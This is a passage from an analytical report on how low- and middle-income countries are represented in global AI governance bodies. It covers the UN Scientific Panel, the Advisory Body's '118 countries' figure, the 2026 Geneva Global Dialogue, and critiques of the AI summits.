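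Three of the five company employees were listed under LMICs, so Google and OpenAI staff helped to make the body look less dominated by rich countries. Without the five, the LMIC share would have been slightly lower, at 13 of 33, or 39%. Readers cannot tell from the total alone that it includes OpenAI's chief technology officer.

### The rules for the Scientific Panel

Member states set the selection rules for the Scientific Panel in advance, in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot be members. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other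 from a developing one.

The General Assembly also asked for geographical balance and for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. It set no quota for either, and the limit of two members per country does not guarantee balance. Twenty high-income countries with two members each could fill the Panel, and the UN has 64 high-income members. The limit mainly stops a few countries with many AI researchers from taking most of the seats. It also means that China and India together can have at most four seats, or 10%, although they have about a third of the world's people.

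Tech Policy Press published an article arguing that the limit could exclude world-class experts. That is surely true in some cases, but the UN had plenty of candidates to choose from. According to its *FAQ* on the Panel, it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in an open call that lasted just over five weeks. The chair of the Safety Report recruited its writing team without such a limit, and Concordia AI was the only LMIC organisation on it.

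Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates together with the UN's digital office (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them by recorded vote. In March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

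Seventeen of the Panel's 40 members (43%) are from LMICs, or 16 (40%) without Ethiopia, which was unclassified that year. The Panel has eight African members, two more than the Advisory Body had, and four from Latin America and the Caribbean, the same number as the Advisory Body. One of the eight is from Burkina Faso and another is from Uganda, both low-income countries that have signed none of the summit texts.

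LMICs have far fewer members when counted by employer. Dieng, Heidari, Orji and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt all work at universities in high-income countries, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan works for PATH, an American health organisation. The cases of Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, are less clear. LMICs have 12 of the 40 members (30%) if these two are included and ten (25%) if they are not. Both figures assume that members with no stated workplace work in their home countries. No member listed under a high-income country appears to work in an LMIC.

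The limit on nationality has little effect on where members work. Only two are listed under the United States, but at least seven work mainly for American universities or companies. Princeton has two members, Dieng and a Latvian colleague, which is as many as China has. Princeton and ETH Zurich, which also has two, have both reached the limit on affiliation. That limit seems more useful than the one on nationality for keeping a few rich institutions from dominating.

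Some members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The General Assembly required company employees to disclose their interests but did not bar them from serving.

Panel members have more control over their report than government nominees have over Bengio's Safety Report. Members must commit to drafting and reviewing, and the UN says its secretariat does not direct their scientific work or approve their findings. An LMIC researcher on the Panel can therefore write part of the assessment, whereas a nominee to the Safety Report can only comment on someone else's draft. How the 40 members divide the writing is a separate question.

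| Body | How members got their place | Total counted | From LMICs, by country | From LMICs, by employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report panel, 2025 | Government nomination | 30 countries | 11 (37%) | – |
| Safety Report panel, 2026 | Government nomination | 29 countries | 11 (38%) | – |
| Safety Report writers, 2025 | Recruited for the report | 30 people | Not published | 1 (3%) |
| Safety Report writers, 2026 | Recruited for the report | 33 people | Not published | 1 (3%) |
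| Network of safety institutes | Agreement among governments | 9 countries | 1 (11%) | – |
| UN Advisory Body | Choice of the Secretary-General | 38 people | 16 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| UN Scientific Panel | Appointment by the General Assembly | 40 people | 17 (43%) | 10 to 12 (25–30%) |

All of these shares are below the LMIC share of UN membership, which is two thirds. The UN bodies come closest, but they are only a few percentage points ahead of the Safety Report's panel. The gap between that panel and the report's writers is larger.

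The bodies also share members, so adding up their seats would count some people more than once. Five of the Scientific Panel's 40 members had already worked on the first full Safety Report: Bengio, Heidari, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Balaraman Ravindran of India and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. Three of the five are from LMICs. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was both China's nominee to the Safety Report and a member of the Advisory Body.

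Experienced people are useful on a new body, but a country with few specialists takes a risk if it keeps relying on the same ones. Philip Thigo sat on the Advisory Body while advising the Kenyan government, and then represented Kenya at the first meeting of the institutes' network.

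## Belonging: the 118 countries left out and the move to the UN

In 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of seven leading initiatives on AI governance. This figure, the most quoted in debates on the subject, is roughly a count of membership. Membership lasts longer than a summit invitation or an expert's seat, because a member keeps its place whoever hosts the meeting. A government invited to one summit has no right to attend the next, and an expert's seat lapses when the term ends.

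The figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The Body took a sample of seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group drafting an AI convention for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation (2022–2024)
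- a ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI, which supports joint research on responsible AI (2022)
- a ministers' statement from the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

It then counted how many of the seven each country had joined.

| Initiatives joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
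| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| None | 118 |

Of the 75 countries that had joined at least one initiative, 44 had joined only one or two. The 118 that had joined none are spread very unevenly across the regional groups that the UN uses for elections. One of these is the Western European and Others Group, whose "others" include the United States, Canada and Australia.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
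|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

### What the count measures

The Body counted a country as taking part if it had endorsed the relevant text, except for the Council of Europe convention, where a place in the drafting group was enough. Two years of work on a treaty therefore counts the same as a signature on a ministers' statement.

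Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) joined everything. No other country could have scored seven, because G7 membership is closed. G20 membership is also closed, so a country outside both groups could score five at most. The highest scores therefore reflect the entry rules as much as interest in AI.

Those rules do not explain why 118 countries were left out, because the other five initiatives all included some countries from outside their core membership. Egypt signed up to the OECD principles without belonging to the OECD, Senegal joined the Global Partnership, and Britain could have invited any government to Bletchley. The countries in the bottom row took part in none of these five initiatives and belonged to neither of the two clubs.

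Europe's nearly perfect record depends heavily on one item in the sample, the Council of Europe's convention. All 46 Council members could help draft it, including Andorra, Monaco and San Marino. The one Eastern European country left out is almost certainly Belarus, which is not a member. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, therefore counts as included, while Bangladesh, with more than 170 million, does not.

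The Body also left out regional initiatives, so a text from the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could not count. A government that had put its effort into a regional strategy therefore looks the same as one that had done nothing. The Body did count the Council of Europe convention, presumably as an interregional text because the United States, Japan and several Latin American countries had joined the drafting.

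Membership of the European Union or the African Union did not count as taking part either. For the EU, this makes no difference to the 118, because each of its 27 members had joined something in its own name. But the African Union joined the G20 in 2023, and if that had counted for its members, all 48 African countries in the bottom row would have left it. However, the G20 had adopted its AI principles four years earlier, so few people would say that a country such as Chad had helped to shape them.

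The Body's most important exclusion was the UN's own work. It did not count UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics or the two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly, so no country would have scored zero if the sample had included those resolutions. The 118 countries were missing from seven initiatives outside the UN, so it is wrong to describe them as absent from AI governance altogether.

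Most of the 118 countries left out have small AI sectors. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence notes in its slides on the report that nine of them are among the "top-60 AI nations". The other 109 rank lower or not at all, so the count partly reflects which countries have an AI industry. But a weak industry does not explain why the nine had not joined any of the initiatives counted.

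### The figure after Paris and New Delhi

The Body's sample ends in May 2024, before the two summits with the longest lists of signatories. The regional totals show which countries had already joined at least one initiative, so it is possible to estimate what those summits would change. For example, only six African countries had joined one, and they must be Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda (through Bletchley), South Africa (through the G20), Egypt and Senegal.

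Adding the Paris statement would reduce the number of countries left out only from 118 to 113. All its signatories except Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand had joined at least one of the seven initiatives.

New Delhi makes a much larger difference. Its 90 signatories include at least 21 countries from the bottom row: eight from Africa, at least six from Latin America and the Caribbean, and at least seven from Asia. The number could be as high as 36, because at least 54 of the 90 had already joined one of the seven initiatives. With both summits counted, between 80 and 95 countries would still be in none of the nine initiatives. The number of African countries left out would fall from 48 to 39, which is still 72% of the continent's countries.

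People still quote the old number. In the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, a session on AI safety in Geneva in July 2026, a speaker gave 118 as the current figure and credited it to the UN Scientific Panel's new report. The figure was two years old and came from the Advisory Body. It would be accurate to say that 118 countries had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN by mid-2024, and that the number is probably below 100 if the later summits are counted. The drop is less of an improvement than it seems, because a country could leave this group by signing the New Delhi declaration after the summit had ended.

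### From the Compact to the resolution

The Advisory Body's remedy was to create forums with universal membership, so that neither a host nor the existing members could keep a country out. It proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments, companies and civil society, and a global fund to help countries pay for computing power, data and skills.

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its report. They committed themselves to the panel and the dialogue, but made no firm promise of money for poorer countries. In a passage the Body quotes in its slides, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the idea of a fund into account.

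The Compact left the details to a later resolution, which member states spent much of the following year negotiating. Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica ran the talks as facilitators and looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both countries were in the World Bank's high-income group when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, Costa Rica having joined that July.

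The speeches that day suggest what the two largest blocs had wanted. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to more than governments. Iraq spoke for China and the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. It said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should take this for a compromise on its priorities, which were help with building capacity and a meaningful part in AI processes. A bloc usually talks about its flexibility when it has given something up, but neither speaker identified the concessions, so it is hard to say who gave up more.

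The United States asked for a vote on another text at the same meeting but not on the AI resolution, so the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. Consensus means only that no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, so some of the 193 may not have been in favour.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 candidates for the Scientific Panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

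Uruguay, replying for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the bloc's demand for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that anyone had called a vote on something so important. The two speakers disagreed about what the Panel was for. The United States objected mainly to regulation, although the Panel only assesses evidence and cannot regulate. The Group of 77 treated the vote as a question of who gets to take part, which the United States had not raised.

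The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who Ukraine's representative said had a management role at a large state-owned bank. Mexico was in favour but regretted that countries had to vote on the list as a whole.

Only one country sided with the United States, but 72 member states, more than a third, recorded no vote. The result is therefore an imperfect measure of American isolation, though people often cite it as one. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so a full turnout by that bloc alone would have produced more than 117 votes. Two of its members, Paraguay and Tunisia, did not vote with it. Some of the missing governments may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, and others may have had no delegate available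 that afternoon.

The vote also shows how universal membership can limit a powerful government's influence. At a summit, such a government can often get a sentence removed by threatening not to sign. In the General Assembly, the United States had only one vote and could not stop the Panel from going ahead.

### What the Group of 77 asked for

The President of the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first round. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* welcomes the choice as an effort to move away from the "usual clique of Western nations". This is only half right, because Estonia belongs to the EU and had joined several of the seven initiatives. El Salvador is the more striking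 choice because it is a middle-income country and, by the reconstruction above, one of the 118 countries left out.

At the first consultation, in January 2026, Uruguay asked for a dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the results. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also calls for financing and for technology transfer from developed to developing countries. The preference for governments over other participants is partly practical, because most large AI companies and well-funded campaign groups are based in rich countries, and a forum that gave every participant equal weight would favour those countries again.

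By the second consultation, in April, the G77 had moved on to more practical requests. It asked what had happened to the travel support that resolution 79/325 provides for, and whether there would be interpretation. It wanted more speaking time for governments, and it wanted the co-chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once. On substance, it found too little about financing and nothing about the environmental costs of AI, including the mining of minerals that often come from the Global South.

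The Group got some of what it asked for. The organisers in Geneva provided headsets with interpretation in six languages. But the final timetable, in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had thematic sessions running at the same time, which the Group had asked the co-chairs to avoid. One reason may be that many people wanted a role. In a June letter to delegations, the UN (2026) co-chairs reported 366 expressions of interest in co-leading the thematic discussions, from almost 200 people and organisations.

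### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening speech, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every country has a seat" at the table for the first time and that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*. All 193 could attend, but delegations came from 163, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

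Other sources give different totals. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives only 2,200 participants, from over 100 countries. Some of these figures probably count people who registered, or participants' home countries. The figure of 163 is best for comparing governments because it counts delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' own summary also gives this figure, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations.

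The lower figure is still far above that of any summit. Even if all 75 countries that had joined one of the seven initiatives came to Geneva, at least 86 of the 118 countries in the bottom row, nearly three quarters, must have come too. (This allows for the possibility that the 163 include the UN's two observer states, the Vatican and Palestine.) Many of those 86 were perhaps sending a delegation to a meeting on AI governance for the first time.

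The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both attended but did not send their leaders. The American speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about bridging AI divides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). Germany sent its digital minister, and a director-general of the European Commission spoke for the EU.

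Uruguay again spoke for the Group of 77 and China. In its Geneva statement, the Group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the next divide will be over the capacity to shape the technology as well as access to it. It called the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, and proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, opens its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) in almost the same way and adds that a "handful of large economies" cannot decide the matter alone.

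Speaking as a bloc gives small countries more weight, but it can hide their individual views. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the Group of 77's statement, which Uruguay read out for more than 130 governments. Uruguay's own national statement did refer to AI grounded in human rights law, as did those of the EU and Australia. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries. EJIL: Talk! concluded that access to technology was the one theme on which participants might reach real commitments.

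The earlier written consultation, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, had produced a similar result. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking does not separate governments by income, so it cannot show a difference between developing and developed countries.

### What came of the meeting

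The main product of the Geneva discussion was an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, released on 8 September. Governments did not negotiate a declaration, and the summary is the co-chairs' own account, so no government had to accept its wording.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides that determine which countries can build and govern it, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation beyond any single government or company. The first two are close to what the Group of 77 had been saying since January, including its point that access is not enough without capacity. The third includes the human rights language that the group's statement had left out. Developing countries' priorities are more prominent here than in any of the four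 summit texts, though that is easier to do in a document that nobody has to sign.

The UN also used the second day to launch an improved online catalogue of its AI work. According to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, officials introducing the catalogue counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involved more than one body. Most were tools and research, and training was much less common. A ministry looking for a course or a fellowship now has one place to search, but the catalogue mostly organises help that already existed.

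There was less progress on money. Guterres said he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global fund, almost two years after the Advisory Body had proposed one. He called public spending on AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure the year before. More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI training and expertise. By the Group of 77's own test, the Geneva meeting had produced plans and a better catalogue.

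Opinions of the meeting were still fairly positive. At a discussion later that month at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, more than one participant called the Geneva meeting the first genuine opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. Participants also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the Scientific Panel has three years.

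That meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Both are high-income countries, so no low- or middle-income country will co-chair the second round. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a Caribbean island state of about 47,000 people, a member of the Group of 77 and, like El Salvador, one of the 118.

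### What a seat does not provide

Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, told the opening session that effective participation takes much more than being in the room. Countries also need skills, infrastructure, financing and institutions, she said. The most basic need is staff. A large foreign ministry can send a lawyer to one session and an engineer to another while a third official drafts the minister's speech. A delegation of two has to choose between sessions, and may be following several other negotiations in the same week. Geneva also hosted the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society that week, which saved on flights but gave small delegations more to cover.

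Technical knowledge is harder to supply than travel money. The Scientific Panel should help by giving every government the same assessment to start from, including those that could never commission one. But ministries still have to work out what the findings mean for their own country's hospitals or elections. The Panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to protect its independence and keep its evidence out of politics. This leaves more work for governments, especially those with the fewest specialists. The Group of 77 warned in April that the programme might allow too little time for questions to the experts.

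A seat also gives a country no power over the governments and companies that build frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the Panel's preliminary report. Everyone else, including the other 191 member states, has about 10%. The Dialogue cannot require a company to delay a model, share its test results or sell access at a lower price, and nobody proposed giving it that power in resolution 79/325.

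American officials oppose global governance of AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward" it, as the Center on International Cooperation reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking at the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council has only 15 members, so a subject can move to the UN without moving to a forum that includes every country.

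Governments also kept making arrangements outside the UN. In June, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of several frontier AI companies at a summit to which France had also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. In July, twenty-nine countries, few of them African, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, for securing supplies of chips and minerals. El Salvador joined it in June, less than two weeks before co-chairing the Dialogue in Geneva. Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion, and the Dialogue cannot offer that.

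That September, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly, up from five delegations four years earlier. During the same period, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents through bilateral talks.

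## The charge that these forums centre developed economies

Since before the first AI summit opened, critics have accused the summits of serving rich countries. In the week of Bletchley, the Cambridge researcher Sebastián Lehuedé wrote on a London School of Economics blog that its participants and themes "do not reflect the truly global character of AI". In May 2026, after four summits, Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish wrote in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, a brief for the South Centre, that the many high-level AI events of recent years had contributed to a system that "marginalises many developing countries' priorities".

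Few critics set out the whole argument, but most versions rest on four claims:

1. Low- and middle-income countries have fewer places in these forums than they should.
2. The LMICs that do have a place have little influence.
3. The agenda reflects the concerns of rich countries, with frontier risk ahead of access to AI, labour and local harms.
4. People affected by a technology should have a say in its rules.

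The claims about places, influence and the agenda are mostly factual, and any of them could be true without the others. The complaint also depends on a moral claim about affected people, because a host who rejected that claim could accept the others and see nothing wrong.

### Too few places by which measure

By number of states, the charge holds for every summit. Low- and middle-income countries make up about two thirds of the UN's members but have never made up half of the signatories. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) also object to "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" at the meetings that Britain, South Korea and France led.

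The hosts' record looks much better when measured by population, mainly because of India and China. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) appeal to population in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* when they write that AI governance should address the needs of the more than 80% of people who live in the Global Majority.

Hosts who mainly want the leading AI powers would judge representation by AI capacity rather than by the number of states or people. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) includes, among its options for choosing guests, inviting mainly countries with "proven expertise in AI technologies and their governance". By computing power, LMICs were overrepresented at Bletchley, because they were 36% of the countries there but have between 15% and 25% of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers, and most of that is in China. Africa had three of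 the 28 countries. According to Dalberg, it has 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and its AI start-ups received $220 million of the $91.9 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2023.

Other measures of AI development lead to the opposite conclusion. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. If places at Bletchley had been allocated by share of patents, LMICs would have had at least two thirds of them, but nearly all of those would have gone to China. Patent counts are also a poor measure of the quality of inventions.

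Allocating places by AI development makes some sense for a meeting meant to get the builders of frontier models to restrain themselves. It makes much less sense for New Delhi, where the themes were access and adoption, and the countries without AI industries had the most at stake. This way of allocating places is also circular, because a country with few chips gets little say in the rules, including those that affect whether it can get more. Okolo and Raji describe a "reinforcing cycle" in which economic power and power over governance strengthen each other.

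The critics' figures are not always reliable. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) puts the New Delhi signatories at 75% Global South and 35% Global North, which adds up to 110%. It also lists China among the signatories that made Bletchley "Global-North dominated". Counting China as part of the North makes any summit look less representative, and far less representative when measured by population.

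In *AI Action Summit: A predictable but important event*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC complained that Latin America was "largely absent" from Paris. It named 12 Latin American and Caribbean countries as signatories of the declaration, but the official lists include only four, so the region was even less represented than TEDIC thought.

Dalberg's view of the same summit is much more positive because it looked at Africa. It names nine African countries whose leaders were in Paris and describes an "Africa AI Village" where start-ups and research hubs showed their work. It considers Paris the first summit where African participation went beyond governments and policymakers. Four of the nine countries (Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius and Togo) did not sign the declaration. Paris may well have been an improvement for African participants and a disappointment for Latin American ones,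 and a single LMIC total would not show that difference.

### Whether those present have influence

Okolo and Raji argue that Global Majority countries should help originate agreements. They say it is not enough to invite these countries to the sidelines of a meeting or to let them sign agreements "after they have been drafted". In *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* (2026), the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil reports that the leader of a civil society group made a similar point at a side event in New Delhi, saying that it doesn't matter if you are in the living-room photo when the important decisions are made in the kitchen.

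One reply to this charge is that some low- and middle-income countries have helped run these forums. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi. Brazil and Kenya co-chaired working groups for the New Delhi summit, and Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

India also used its position to change what the summits discussed. Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) describes India's theme of "democratisation" as partly a hedge against rules dominated by advanced economies. India emphasised affordable computing power and multilingual AI, signalling that governance should mean more than restrictive regulation. Narayanan and Danish are more enthusiastic, arguing that New Delhi showed how the concerns of developing countries can be "placed at the heart of the global AI agenda". The Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*,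 a summary of a discussion with two Brazilian officials, also describes a shift towards "a stronger voice" for emerging economies.

However, titles and themes are weak evidence of influence. A better test is whether a government got what it wanted. Brazil is a useful case because its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was open about his aims.

Dias (2026) reports in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that Lula went to New Delhi to argue for digital sovereignty and for AI governance through the UN. Under Brazil's chairmanship in 2025, leaders of the BRICS group of large emerging economies had already called on the UN to take the lead on global AI rules. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. It calls instead for international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement", in which companies and other groups take part alongside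 governments.

Brazil signed anyway. The policy specialist James Görgen wrote in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026) that Lula was reluctant and that Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. This is plausible, since the text left out what Lula had asked for, but Görgen does not identify his source. Dias repeats the account but takes it from Görgen, so she does not independently confirm it.

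Brazil had also co-chaired the working group on security with Japan. Data Privacy Brasil complains in *Global AI Governance* that the declaration fails even to acknowledge the group's results. This seems too harsh. According to Narayanan and Danish, the initiatives named in the declaration build on the working groups' recommendations, and one is a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. But governments only took note of the collection, so Brazil and Japan did not get much for their work.

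India controlled the text and disagrees with Brazil on AI regulation, so the omission of the UN was not clearly a defeat of Brazil by rich countries. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* describes Brazil as demanding rights-based regulation and clearer obligations for large technology companies, and India as closer to the United States and treating those companies as "essential infrastructure". India may have left out the UN to please Washington, or because it did not itself much want UN-led governance.

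The record therefore supports the charge for most low- and middle-income countries, but not for India. India gained real influence over the agenda by hosting, while the text shows little influence from Brazil, which was a co-chair. Some rich countries that neither hosted nor co-chaired may have had as little influence, although EU members had several rounds of comments before Paris.

Görgen argues, more radically, that the summits were the wrong place to look for power. During the New Delhi summit, India joined the American-led group Pax Silica, whose members can get help from US diplomats in buying advanced chips. Brazil is not a member. In Görgen's view, Brazil took part in the summits, where governments celebrate principles, but not in the group where they write the rules.

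If he is right, the charge against the summits loses some of its force, because it matters less who dominates a forum that decides little. But the AI Now Institute, an American research group, points out that the heads of the technology companies attend the summits while ignoring other global forums. A minister from a small or poor country who wants to question the people building frontier models therefore has few better opportunities, provided the minister can get into the same room.

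### Frontier risk and harms closer to home

Lehuedé objected that the Bletchley agenda covered only misuse and loss of control. He called these "hypothetical and apocalyptic scenarios" that did not address the concerns of countries already dealing with concrete harm. He had interviewed residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, who were fighting a planned Google data centre. They expected it to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. He also mentioned damage from lithium mining in South America and Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling data for AI systems, some of it disturbing.

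Lehuedé's description of the agenda was somewhat too narrow, since one Bletchley roundtable covered frontier AI's effects on society, including election disruption and bias. But an account from Chinasa T. Okolo, who attended the summit, supports his point about labour. She told Scientific American (*AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, 2023) that the main conversations left out the harms to data labellers, whom she considers arguably the most essential workers in AI development. More recently, Research ICT Africa has argued that discussions of frontier risk ignore AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections in its region.

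One answer is that severe AI risks would also affect low- and middle-income countries. If a terrorist used an American model to help make a virus, it would spread to poorer countries too. Countries with weak hospitals would probably suffer most.

Some researchers in the Global South take these risks very seriously. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, a research group in Kenya, assume that advanced AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could do more to prevent one than most people in the field think.

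They give several technical reasons. A country might build supercomputers powerful enough to train dangerous models, or host data centres that foreign developers use for the same purpose. Someone there might adapt a powerful model that a company has released openly. Developers also use human ratings of a model's answers to train it, and much of this rating work could take place in the Global South. In each case, domestic regulation would affect safety elsewhere.

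The possibility of home-built supercomputers looks less important now that the United States and China have about 90% of the capacity. India had four of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2023, far short of what frontier training requires. Openly released models are a better reason, because anyone with enough skill can modify them. The argument about people who rate answers also connects two debates that are usually separate. Lehuedé treats low-paid data work in Kenya as an example of a harm that the safety agenda leaves out, while Abungu and colleagues argue that similar work could give a government some influence over how safely developers train their models.

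LMIC governments also endorsed the language on risk at Bletchley and in Seoul. Kenya and Rwanda did so voluntarily, and it would be patronising to assume that they did not mean it. But the hosts chose the subject. When LMICs have set the agenda, they have usually started with other subjects, such as jobs, data and computing power in Kigali and access to AI resources in New Delhi. The critics are probably right that frontier risk is not the first priority for LMICs, even if LMICs don't dismiss it.

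Frontier risk is less clearly a rich country's concern. The most prominent complaints about the Bletchley agenda came from organisations in rich countries. Eleven groups at the summit published an open letter arguing that it overlooked discrimination, economic displacement and exploitation. The chief executive of one signatory, the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, said the focus on long-term safety might distract from the ways AI already affects people's rights. The disagreement over present and future harms exists within countries as well as between them. Loss of control has also become harder to dismiss as a distant worry since the UN Security Council discussed it in September 2026.

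Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the agenda had moved from AI safety towards adoption and development by the New Delhi summit. Critics who objected only to the emphasis on frontier risk had reason to welcome this change.

Labour and local harms did not become the focus of the French and Indian summits. Sinha (2026) argues in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that France and India ran their summits as trade events, mainly to attract private investment, and gave little space to privacy, discrimination or the distribution of AI's benefits. India expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years.

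Sinha relies on an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Its founder, Apar Gupta, criticised the summit in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). In the version republished by The Wire, he attributes about 40% of the sessions to government bodies and another 35% to multinational companies and industry associations. These figures classify sessions by organiser, not by topic. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* gives a more favourable account of the content and reports discussions of language, culture, bias, online safety and jobs.

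Data Privacy Brasil complained that the New Delhi summit still favoured "innovation and future risks" over the needs of the Global South. The complaint is only half convincing, because innovation was a theme throughout but the declaration contains nothing on frontier risk.

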